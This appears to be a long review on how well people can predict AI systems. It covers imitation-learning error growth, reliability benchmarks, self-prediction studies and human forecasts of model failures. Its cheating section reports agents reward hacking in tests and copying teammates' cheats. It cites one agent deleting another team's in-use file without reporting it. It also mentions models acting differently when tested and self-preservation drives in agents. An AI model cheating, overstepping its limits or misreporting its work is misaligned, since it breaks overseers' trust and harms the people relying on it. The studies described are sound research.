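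Several readers doubted that Conjecture could build such a system. One thought the plan resembled the AI that researchers tried to build before deep learning, which worked far less well. Another estimated that the project would take 10 to 15 years at Conjecture's scale, and that finishing it in two or three would cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A third said the proposal sounded like a wish rather than a research agenda. Conjecture had withheld most technical details to avoid helping companies that were racing to build more powerful AI. When *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked why the system's architecture should turn out human-like, the reply promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, but a later reader was still asking whether the answers would come.

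In December 2024, two of Conjecture's founders, Leahy and Alfour, gave part of the answer in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. By then the company had built Tactics, a platform for running small programs that call language models, and an early version of a programming language for writing them. One inspiration was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them. People can see what Voyager has learned by reading these programs. But its library soon filled up with near-duplicates such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2", and Leahy and Alfour admitted that a growing collection of programs can become unreadable as a whole, even if each program is readable.

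Cognitive Emulation was the last and most speculative of the roadmap's five phases. Conjecture also wanted to train a model on patterns of reasoning without facts, then add facts one at a time and check what the model learned from each, but it could not afford to. On its *Tactics* page, Conjecture called the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and advertised for partners.

Critics of the roadmap asked how it would solve the hard problems of controlling powerful AI. Leahy replied that the aim was to avoid those problems by not building AI that powerful. If developers cannot ensure that a system will behave properly, they can choose not to build it. He conceded that whether companies accept this restraint is a political question. In March 2026, he announced that Conjecture was closing. The proposal, the introduction and the roadmap report no experiment in which people tried to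 predict a system built this way, so the central claim remains untested.

### Bounded alignment

Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, also wants AI to be more like living things, but promises much less. He borrows from bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information settle for decisions that are good enough. In his terms, an agent has bounded alignment if almost everyone it affects finds its behaviour "almost always acceptable", though not necessarily the best possible. People expect about the same from a well-behaved colleague or a trained dog.

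He argues that developers cannot do better, because the qualities that make an agent useful also make it risky. A robot waiter needs to act without constant instructions, invent its own solutions, revise its plans and keep learning, or it would be useless whenever something unexpected happened. These same abilities could also allow it to deceive or disobey.

Minai therefore wants people and agents to have a workable theory of mind for each other, meaning an idea of what the other perceives, wants and is likely to do. He says the obvious way to achieve this is to make agents process information, represent the world and form motives more like animals and people do. He also wants agents to learn values in stages as their abilities grow, as children do. Developers currently train a powerful model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which Minai compares to civilising an adult who grew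 up among wolves. He still expects careful upbringing to fail sometimes under stress or bad influence, as it does with people.

Minai also doubts that testing an agent before release can show how it will behave later. An agent that keeps learning will gradually become different from the one its makers tested, whereas an aircraft does not change its own design in flight. Littlewood and Strigini wanted a new run of failure-free testing after each software repair. By that standard, an agent that learns from every conversation would need a new run after each one. Developers could freeze the agent after testing it, but Minai thinks that an agent unable to learn could not cope with a changing world.

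Minai's definition doesn't specify how often "almost always" is. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 99.9% of them are acceptable, it does something unacceptable every day. Minai expects there to be millions or even billions of agents. At that rate, a million agents would produce a million unacceptable actions a day. Bounded alignment is also a rate prediction, so people can expect occasional bad behaviour but can't predict when it will happen.

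Minai and Conjecture disagree about motives, and both positions pose problems for the shared-mind argument. Conjecture wanted to leave out most emotions and desires. But people rely heavily on motives to predict each other, and someone who imagined themselves in the place of a system without fear or ambition would often mispredict its behaviour. Minai considers drives essential to general intelligence, and says that the most basic ones, notably self-preservation, give rise to others such as dominance-seeking. An agent with these drives would be easier to understand, but people might not like the behaviour they predicted. He also suggests limiting agents to a set of well-understood standard models, comparable to species, which would avoid some of this difficulty. A person who has lived with one Labrador can predict a good deal about the next without thinking like a dog.

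### How errors build up in copied behaviour

Imitation learning, or copying recorded human choices, is one way to make a system human-like. But a model that copies individual actions well can still behave unlike a person over a whole task. Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who never drifts onto the verge. The recordings contain no examples of how to get back. If a small mistake takes the model onto the verge, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, and is more likely to make another mistake.

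Let *e* be the chance that the model departs from the human's choice at any one step, measured in situations the human would have reached, and let *T* be the number of steps. The chance that the model has left the human's path by step *t* is at most *te*. In the worst case, every later step is then wrong as well, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

*e* + 2*e* + 3*e* + … + *Te* = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2

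This grows with the square of *T*. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic statement of the result in 2010, with a slightly looser limit of *eT*². If the model instead returned to the human's path immediately after each mistake, it would make only about *eT* wrong steps.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the difference looks like this:

| Length of task | Limit *eT*² | Wrong steps if the model never recovers | Wrong steps if it recovers at once |
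|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10 | about 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | about 370 | 1 |

On the longer task, a model that matches the human 99.9% of the time could spend more than a third of its steps doing something else. A user who predicted its behaviour by asking "what would I do here?" would be right at first and increasingly wrong later.

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model drives, a human records what they would have done in each situation it reaches, and the developers add those corrections to the training data. The model therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes, and the limit falls to roughly *eT* multiplied by the harm from a single mistake. This works well if a human could quickly correct the mistake. If the mistake sends the car over a cliff, the rest of the journey is lost, and the limit is as high as before.

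Later work improved the outlook for simple copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra point out that a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from. If the model uses the same rule at every step, and its developers train it with the standard measure of error for probabilities, *e* shrinks as *T* grows, so the total number of wrong steps rises only in proportion to *T*. They also prove that, without further assumptions, correction by a human cannot be guaranteed to improve on this. But in 2025 Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie found that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task for a broad class of simple copying methods, even if the physical system is stable.

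These results show limits on what copying can guarantee, but a particular model may do much better than the worst case. A short test could still make a model seem more human-like than it will be over a long task, because the largest differences appear late.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make a more radical objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that no practical method can produce human-like cognition by learning from data. Their proof gives an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, every advantage. The engineer can use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and can freely draw error-free examples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program of limited length that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than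 chance:

probability of suitable behaviour ≥ chance + *ε*

If five out of 1,000 possible actions would suit a situation, an action chosen at random has a 0.5% chance of being suitable. The margin *ε* can be small, as long as it does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. The engineer must also finish in polynomial time, which means that the work may grow with, say, the square or cube of the problem's size, but may not double every time the problem gets slightly bigger.

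The proof turns a hard puzzle into a learning task. The solver gets a source of questions with yes-or-no answers and must decide whether some short program gets them all right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that no fast method solves every such puzzle unless a large family of notoriously hard problems also has fast solutions, which most experts doubt. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the engineer therefore cannot have a fast learning method, because anyone could use it to solve the puzzle by giving it the questions and checking whether the resulting program beat chance.

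In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The puzzle's questions and answers can follow any pattern, including ones designed to be as difficult as possible. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains patterns like those. A method could therefore learn human behaviour and still be useless for the puzzle. If the proof were sound, the same reasoning would also show that no machine can learn to predict the tides, because nothing in the proof depends on the examples coming from people.

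Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to say which patterns count. The second is that every learning method favours some patterns over others, so a method may fail on most conceivable data and still do well on the data that people produce. Similarly, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training even a three-unit neural network is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers have since trained much larger ones.

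Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. Language models already do far better than chance at predicting the next word a person will write. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that human behaviour is too complex to learn at any useful scale, though it does not contradict the theorem, which is about what happens as problems grow without limit. Van Rooij and colleagues also warn about "decoys", systems that match human outputs without sharing human cognition, which is a concern that does not depend on the theorem.

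### When the system is better than people

Human-likeness also conflicts with many developers' goal of building AI that does better than people. A spectator who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves. A weaker player must therefore fail to predict some of the moves that make the program stronger. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing a move, move 37, that it had estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times.

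Its success can be easy to predict all the same. Chess ratings turn a difference of *D* points between two players into an expected score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A chess player rated 800 Elo points above their opponent should score about 99%. Someone who hardly knows the rules can therefore predict the result with much more confidence than a grandmaster could predict the next move.

Conjecture accepted that its approach would not extend to superhuman systems. In a 2023 interview, Leahy said he expected that somebody could make a cognitive emulation superhumanly intelligent just by changing some variables, and that the case for its safety would then no longer hold. Minai similarly writes that if agents become much more intelligent than people, people may have no more influence over the agents' attitudes than chimpanzees have over human attitudes.

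In chess, it is enough to predict that an AI will win, because the rules fix both the aim and the permitted moves. An AI agent that manages a company's purchasing has more freedom, so its owner may be sure that it will cut costs without knowing whether it will find a cheaper supplier or deceive the current one. A system with human-like scruples and superhuman skill might solve this problem, since its owner could predict what it would refuse to do without predicting its plans. But the owner would still have to recognise deceptive plans that were too clever for a person to have thought of.

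The owner could instead require the system to use only plans that a person can check beforehand. The system could still do some superhuman work, because people can often follow a solution they could never have found. But the requirement would rule out some of the best work. For example, expert commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake.

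## Laboratory measurements of how much AI behaviour varies

Before relying on an AI system, an owner needs to know how much its behaviour varies between runs. Researchers can measure this by giving the system the same task several times, then changing the wording or the conditions and running it again.

### Running the same agent five times

Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, from which they used 165 questions. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and people typically answer over 90% of them correctly. The second was τ-bench, in which an airline customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and has to leave the booking database in exactly the right state. The team used only 26 of the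 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each instruction. In further runs, the team injected faults, such as tools that timed out or refused a login, with a probability of 20%, and changed details like date formats and field names. The agents rated their own confidence after each task, and another language model checked whether they had broken any rules.

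The team's consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result. If an agent passes with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

With five runs, a task can produce only three different scores:

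| Passes out of five | Score | Chance that two runs agree, at that pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 68% |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 52% |

One odd result out of five is enough to cut the score from 1 to 0.36. But five runs also make an erratic agent look better than it is. An agent that passes exactly half the time will sometimes pass four or five times by luck, so over many tasks its average score is 0.2 instead of 0. Nor do five passes in a row prove much about a single task. At 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 45%. (The team corrected a mistake in an earlier version of its consistency calculation after readers spotted it.)

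The pass rate for a single run can be a misleading guide to repeated use. An agent that passes 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five times in a row and a 12% chance of passing 20 times in a row. To have a 90% chance of five straight passes, an agent needs to pass about 98% of single runs. The 90% agent has a 99.999% chance of passing at least one of five attempts, so it is almost perfect for a programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best, but poor for a company that needs all five to work.

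The 59% figure is based on the agent having the same chance of passing every time. Patterned, the imaginary invoice reader that fails on every handwritten invoice and no others, also has a 90% success rate. If an office runs Patterned five times on one randomly chosen invoice, it has a 90% chance of getting all five runs right, because its answer never changes. If the office instead picks five different invoices at random, the chance falls to 59%, the same as for Scattered, whose failures follow no visible pattern.

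### Small gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months of releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

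Most models handled faults and changed formats well. Rewording affected some models much more than others, which the team found counterintuitive because a broken tool seems a more serious problem than a new phrase. The score for rewording is accuracy on the reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so it could hide some of the variation. An agent that solved 80 of 100 tasks under one wording and a different set of 80 under another would score 1, although a user could not count on it to solve a given task under both.

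The agents' confidence became better calibrated, with Claude models doing particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A company that uses such an agent can trust its average confidence more than before, but may be no better at choosing which of its answers to check. Measured calibration improved when the team dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, because an agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

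The newest models broke fewer of the airline's rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The team left safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. The consistency formula may also explain part of the difference, because it gives a weak model that always fails a hard task a higher score than a stronger model that solves it half the time. Some of the drop in consistency may therefore reflect greater ability.

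The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with one set of supporting software, and other software could give different results. Their safety scores depend on the judgement of a language model, which makes mistakes. Running models at temperature zero may also overstate how reliable agents are in practice, because developers sometimes need a higher temperature for the best accuracy.

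### Consistent errors and scattered errors

To predict failures, a person also needs to know whether an agent repeats the same mistake or makes a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much its individual results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes on every run, and approaches 1 as the mistakes become more scattered.

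Patterned and Scattered illustrate the difference. If a correct reading counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and Scattered's failures are random on each run, Scattered's average result on any invoice is 0.9. Its squared bias is therefore 0.1² = 0.01, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Patterned has no variance, and its squared bias is 1 on the handwritten tenth of the invoices and 0 on the rest.

| | Patterned | Scattered |
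|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 90% |

For pass-or-fail results, error-incoherence is the probability that a failure, picked at random, would have been a success on another run.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all from 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about how an AI should act in risky situations. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

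Errors were more scattered on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because models spend longer on harder questions, the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

Even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may both reason for longer and give a more unusual answer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

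Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, however, errors became more scattered as the models grew, though this trend was noisy.

In a simpler experiment, the team trained models of different sizes to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that their aim improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path. A survey is consistent with this result but is much weaker evidence. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

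Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex work, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, users will find it hard to learn where a system fails, because it may succeed the next time it tries the same task.

The measure supports this forecast less than it seems to, because a model that gets better at hard tasks can appear to become more incoherent. On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate. If a model's pass rate improves from 10% to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 90%, although the variance of its results is 0.09 in both cases. The team scored software repairs by whether the code passed each of a set of tests, so this applies directly to those scores.

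Bias in this sense is also different from having a wrong goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has high bias, but it may only have learned a false fact. An agent with a harmful goal might pursue it by a different method on each run, which could show up as variance. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives behind their tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They warn that bias could come to dominate the errors of capable models trained towards the wrong objective.

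Variance is easier to reduce than bias. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Averaging *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* and left the bias unchanged.

### Forecasting failure from what a task demands

Repeated runs measure how a system behaves on tasks it has already been tested on, but users often bring new ones. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues try to predict performance on a new task from the abilities it demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, and a language model uses these scales to rate each question. Comparing the ratings with a system's past results shows how demanding a question can be before the system starts to fail. A forecasting program can then estimate the system's chance of success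 on a new question.

Suppose a system answers nearly all questions that need up to level 3 knowledge of law, and few that need level 4. A user wants it to interpret a contract clause that needs only simple reasoning but level 4 legal knowledge. The forecast is that it will fail, and the ratings show that the reason is the legal knowledge required. The user can then give the clause to a lawyer and still trust the system with questions that need less legal knowledge.

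Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions better than forecasting programs that used the text of the questions but not the ratings. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that had not been used to train the forecasters, which makes it promising for case prediction.

Run-to-run variation limits any forecast of this kind. If a model solves a task on 70% of runs, a forecast based only on the task can correctly predict the result of a single run at most 70% of the time. The method could also miss failures that depend on something the scales don't cover, such as an unusual file format. Agent tasks are also harder to rate than exam questions, because an early action can make the rest of the task easier or harder.

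### Asking models to predict their own success

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this in three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). In the first, they showed models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success on each task before attempting it. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate.

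Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude models showed a trend towards being less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they could solve.

In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. The model could decline a contract or accept it and attempt a programming task, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. It could also see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers ran 512 such series.

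All the models remained overconfident even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it would succeed at. Its estimates had been somewhat informative from the start, but it had been accepting too many contracts to benefit from them. For example, a model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds on 65% of those averages 15 cents per contract offered.

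The models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they reported. A model that wrongly estimates its chance of success at 80% is acting rationally on that estimate when it accepts. An overconfident agent may therefore carry on when it needs help, even if it is willing to stop and ask.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software repairs and gave a new estimate after each action. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but for most models they didn't. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their discrimination between the two rose early on and then fell below where it had started. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the repairs, became much less overconfident.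 Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others.

Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in newer models, but they tested some later releases and asked for confidence only after the work was done. Accurate confidence after a task can help a user decide what to check, but it may be less useful for deciding whether to hand over the task at all, particularly if a failed attempt does damage. Barkan and colleagues did not test how well people predict their own success at the same coding tasks, so their results don't show whether the models were worse at this than human programmers.

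### How often agents cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing what its user wanted. When it does this by cheating, researchers call it reward hacking. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker includes a cheating rate, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way.

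In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The rates differ enormously between models:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
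| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from the same company can differ greatly, so one Gemini model may not behave like the next. Chance may explain small differences in the table, but it cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom. According to Faisal, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the scores of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

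The overall rates don't show when a model will cheat. Grok 4.7's score of about 50% could come from cheating every time in half the scenarios or half the time in all of them. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each of the scenarios' 11 environments, which should help people tell the two apart. A model that rarely cheats may also be weak in other ways. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

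### From test tasks to real use

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found agents cheating in tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs on tasks that involved breaking into simulated computer systems. This figure cannot be ranked against Gray Swan's rates because they come from different tasks. Neither shows how likely an agent is to cheat on everyday tasks such as booking a holiday.

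To turn a test result into a failure rate for real use, a tester needs to know what users will ask for and how often. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say testers cannot yet apply this definition directly to AI agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, for instance when an agent gets the right result in an unsafe way. Users can also ask for almost anything, and the websites and software that agents work with keep changing. The team therefore presents its scores as a way to compare agents rather than as estimates of how often they will fail in real use.

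Testers can also miss failures. The US standards agency NIST used software to search old test records for cheating and had people confirm the cases it found. NIST warns that the software may have missed others, so its figures are counts of detected cases, not absolute rates for any model. Some models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Of these reports, 43.4% involve overeagerness and 6.0% involve reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about problems they notice, so successful cheating may go unreported. The collection also doesn't include the number of tasks that went well, so it can't be used to calculate a failure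 rate. Still, it suggests that a benchmark for cheating covers only a small part of what bothers users.

Agents may also behave differently in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it, and 34% still cheated when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tested each agent alone could therefore badly underestimate how often a team of them would cheat.

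## Experiments on whether people can predict AI systems

People often decide what to use an AI system for by trying it on a few tasks and guessing what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses and how accurate the guesses are.

### From one answer to the next

In their online survey, participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and logic. They call the rule that people follow the human generalization function:

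*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*)

This is a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, after seeing its answer to question *x*′.

Most pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to change anyone's mind about a model's arithmetic. To find pairs that did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the judgements they had collected, and used it to choose more pairs. Given two new pairs, one that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions suggest that mistakes affect people more than successes. On average, the predicted chance of a revised estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

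People can therefore get less out of a better model if its abilities don't follow the pattern they expect. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people usually learn before multivariable. A user who tries both may give the first model only arithmetic questions, which it will always get right, but conclude that the second is good at all mathematics. If they then give the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong.

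To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. For each question, the score is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and *α* is how bad it is to trust a wrong answer compared with missing a right one. If the two are equally bad, a person should use the model whenever they think it is more likely than not to be right. If trusting a wrong answer is 99 times as bad, they should be 99% sure the model is right before using it. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

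The evidence for this is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the beliefs were BERT's estimates for random pairs of questions, not people's direct answers. The researchers also divided each model's score by the highest it could have reached given its mix of right and wrong answers. At that threshold, the result depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers rather than on how many there are. GPT-4's mistakes may have been slightly harder to foresee, but its users could still have encountered fewer of them. All eight models are now several generations old.

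### Do AI systems fail where people expect?

A natural way to predict an AI system's failures is to assume that it will fail at the things people find hard. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on participants' estimates of the percentage of people who would get it wrong.

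The models generally did worse on questions that people considered harder. But they also failed on very easy ones, and there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions.

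The newer models in the study also declined less often to answer, and they often gave a plausible wrong answer where older models had produced nothing usable. In a second experiment, people judging whether models' answers were right frequently accepted wrong ones. The models' errors and the participants' oversights were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

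These error rates are out of date because the study left out models that use tools or extended reasoning. But newer systems still fail at some things people can do, as Rabanser and colleagues found with the GAIA questions.

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) used 405 questions to test how well 15 models and a group of experts could predict the results of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had no access to web search. They answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and the experts about 20%. Both the models and the experts also rated how feasible it was to work out each answer without running the experiment.

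The experts correctly answered about 5% of the questions they rated impossible to work out and about 80% of those they rated very feasible. The models' own ratings were almost useless for predicting their accuracy, which stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave. This was a worse result than in the coding tests of self-prediction by Barkan and colleagues. But when Sehwag and colleagues sorted the questions by the experts' ratings instead, the models' accuracy rose with feasibility and fell with difficulty. The experts' ratings therefore showed where the models were more likely to succeed, even though the experts hadn't been trying to predict this.

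This is compatible with the earlier finding that models fail on easy questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right, 60% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones. Human difficulty ratings then predict its failure rate well. But it will still get about ten of every 100 easy questions wrong, and the ratings won't show which ones. *SciPredict* has the same limit, because even the experts were wrong on about one in five of the questions they considered most feasible.

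The type of question probably matters too. If the description of an experiment leaves out something that determines the result, neither a chemist nor a model can work it out, because the information is missing from the question. But a long addition is hard for people partly because they have to keep track of many digits, which may not be a problem for a machine. The experts also worked in the fields they were rating, whereas most participants in the 2024 study were not experts.

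### Which errors people can learn

Users can also learn a system's weaknesses from experience, if the weaknesses follow a pattern they can spot. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labels each object as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's advice, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer, which earns nothing. Accepting the advice is therefore worthwhile only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. Players can't judge the objects themselves, so they have to learn when Marvin fails.

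Players improved with practice. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles, but then lost more money on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, the player had worked out that colour didn't matter and made few mistakes from then on.

Players did better when the errors followed a single rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, which meant more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues also found that errors were easier to learn when the rule had no exceptions.

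The game's payoffs show how much this knowledge is worth. Patterned and Scattered, the two imaginary invoice readers, both fail on 10% of invoices. A player who accepted everything would earn an average of 2 cents per invoice with either system. The player cannot do better with Scattered, because its failures have no visible pattern. But a player who has noticed that Patterned fails on handwritten invoices can accept only the typed ones and earn an average of 3.6 cents.

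The researchers paid 25 people to play each version of the game and left out the worst-performing quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried but failed to find the pattern, so the results could make the patterns look easier to learn than they are.

An update can make this knowledge obsolete. Suppose staff at the office using Patterned check all 100 handwritten invoices in every 1,000, so no errors reach the accounts. The developer then releases a version that reads handwriting perfectly but fails on 50 typed invoices in every 1,000. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but until the staff notice the change, they will keep checking the handwritten invoices, and the 50 errors will reach the accounts.

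*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that in three high-stakes fields, updates produced by the machine-learning methods of the time introduced new errors that conflicted with what users had learned. It proposes penalising such errors during training, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for an update that preserves users' knowledge. Commercial language models can be updated without notice, so users may not know that they need to relearn a model's weaknesses.

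### Expecting an AI system to be like a person

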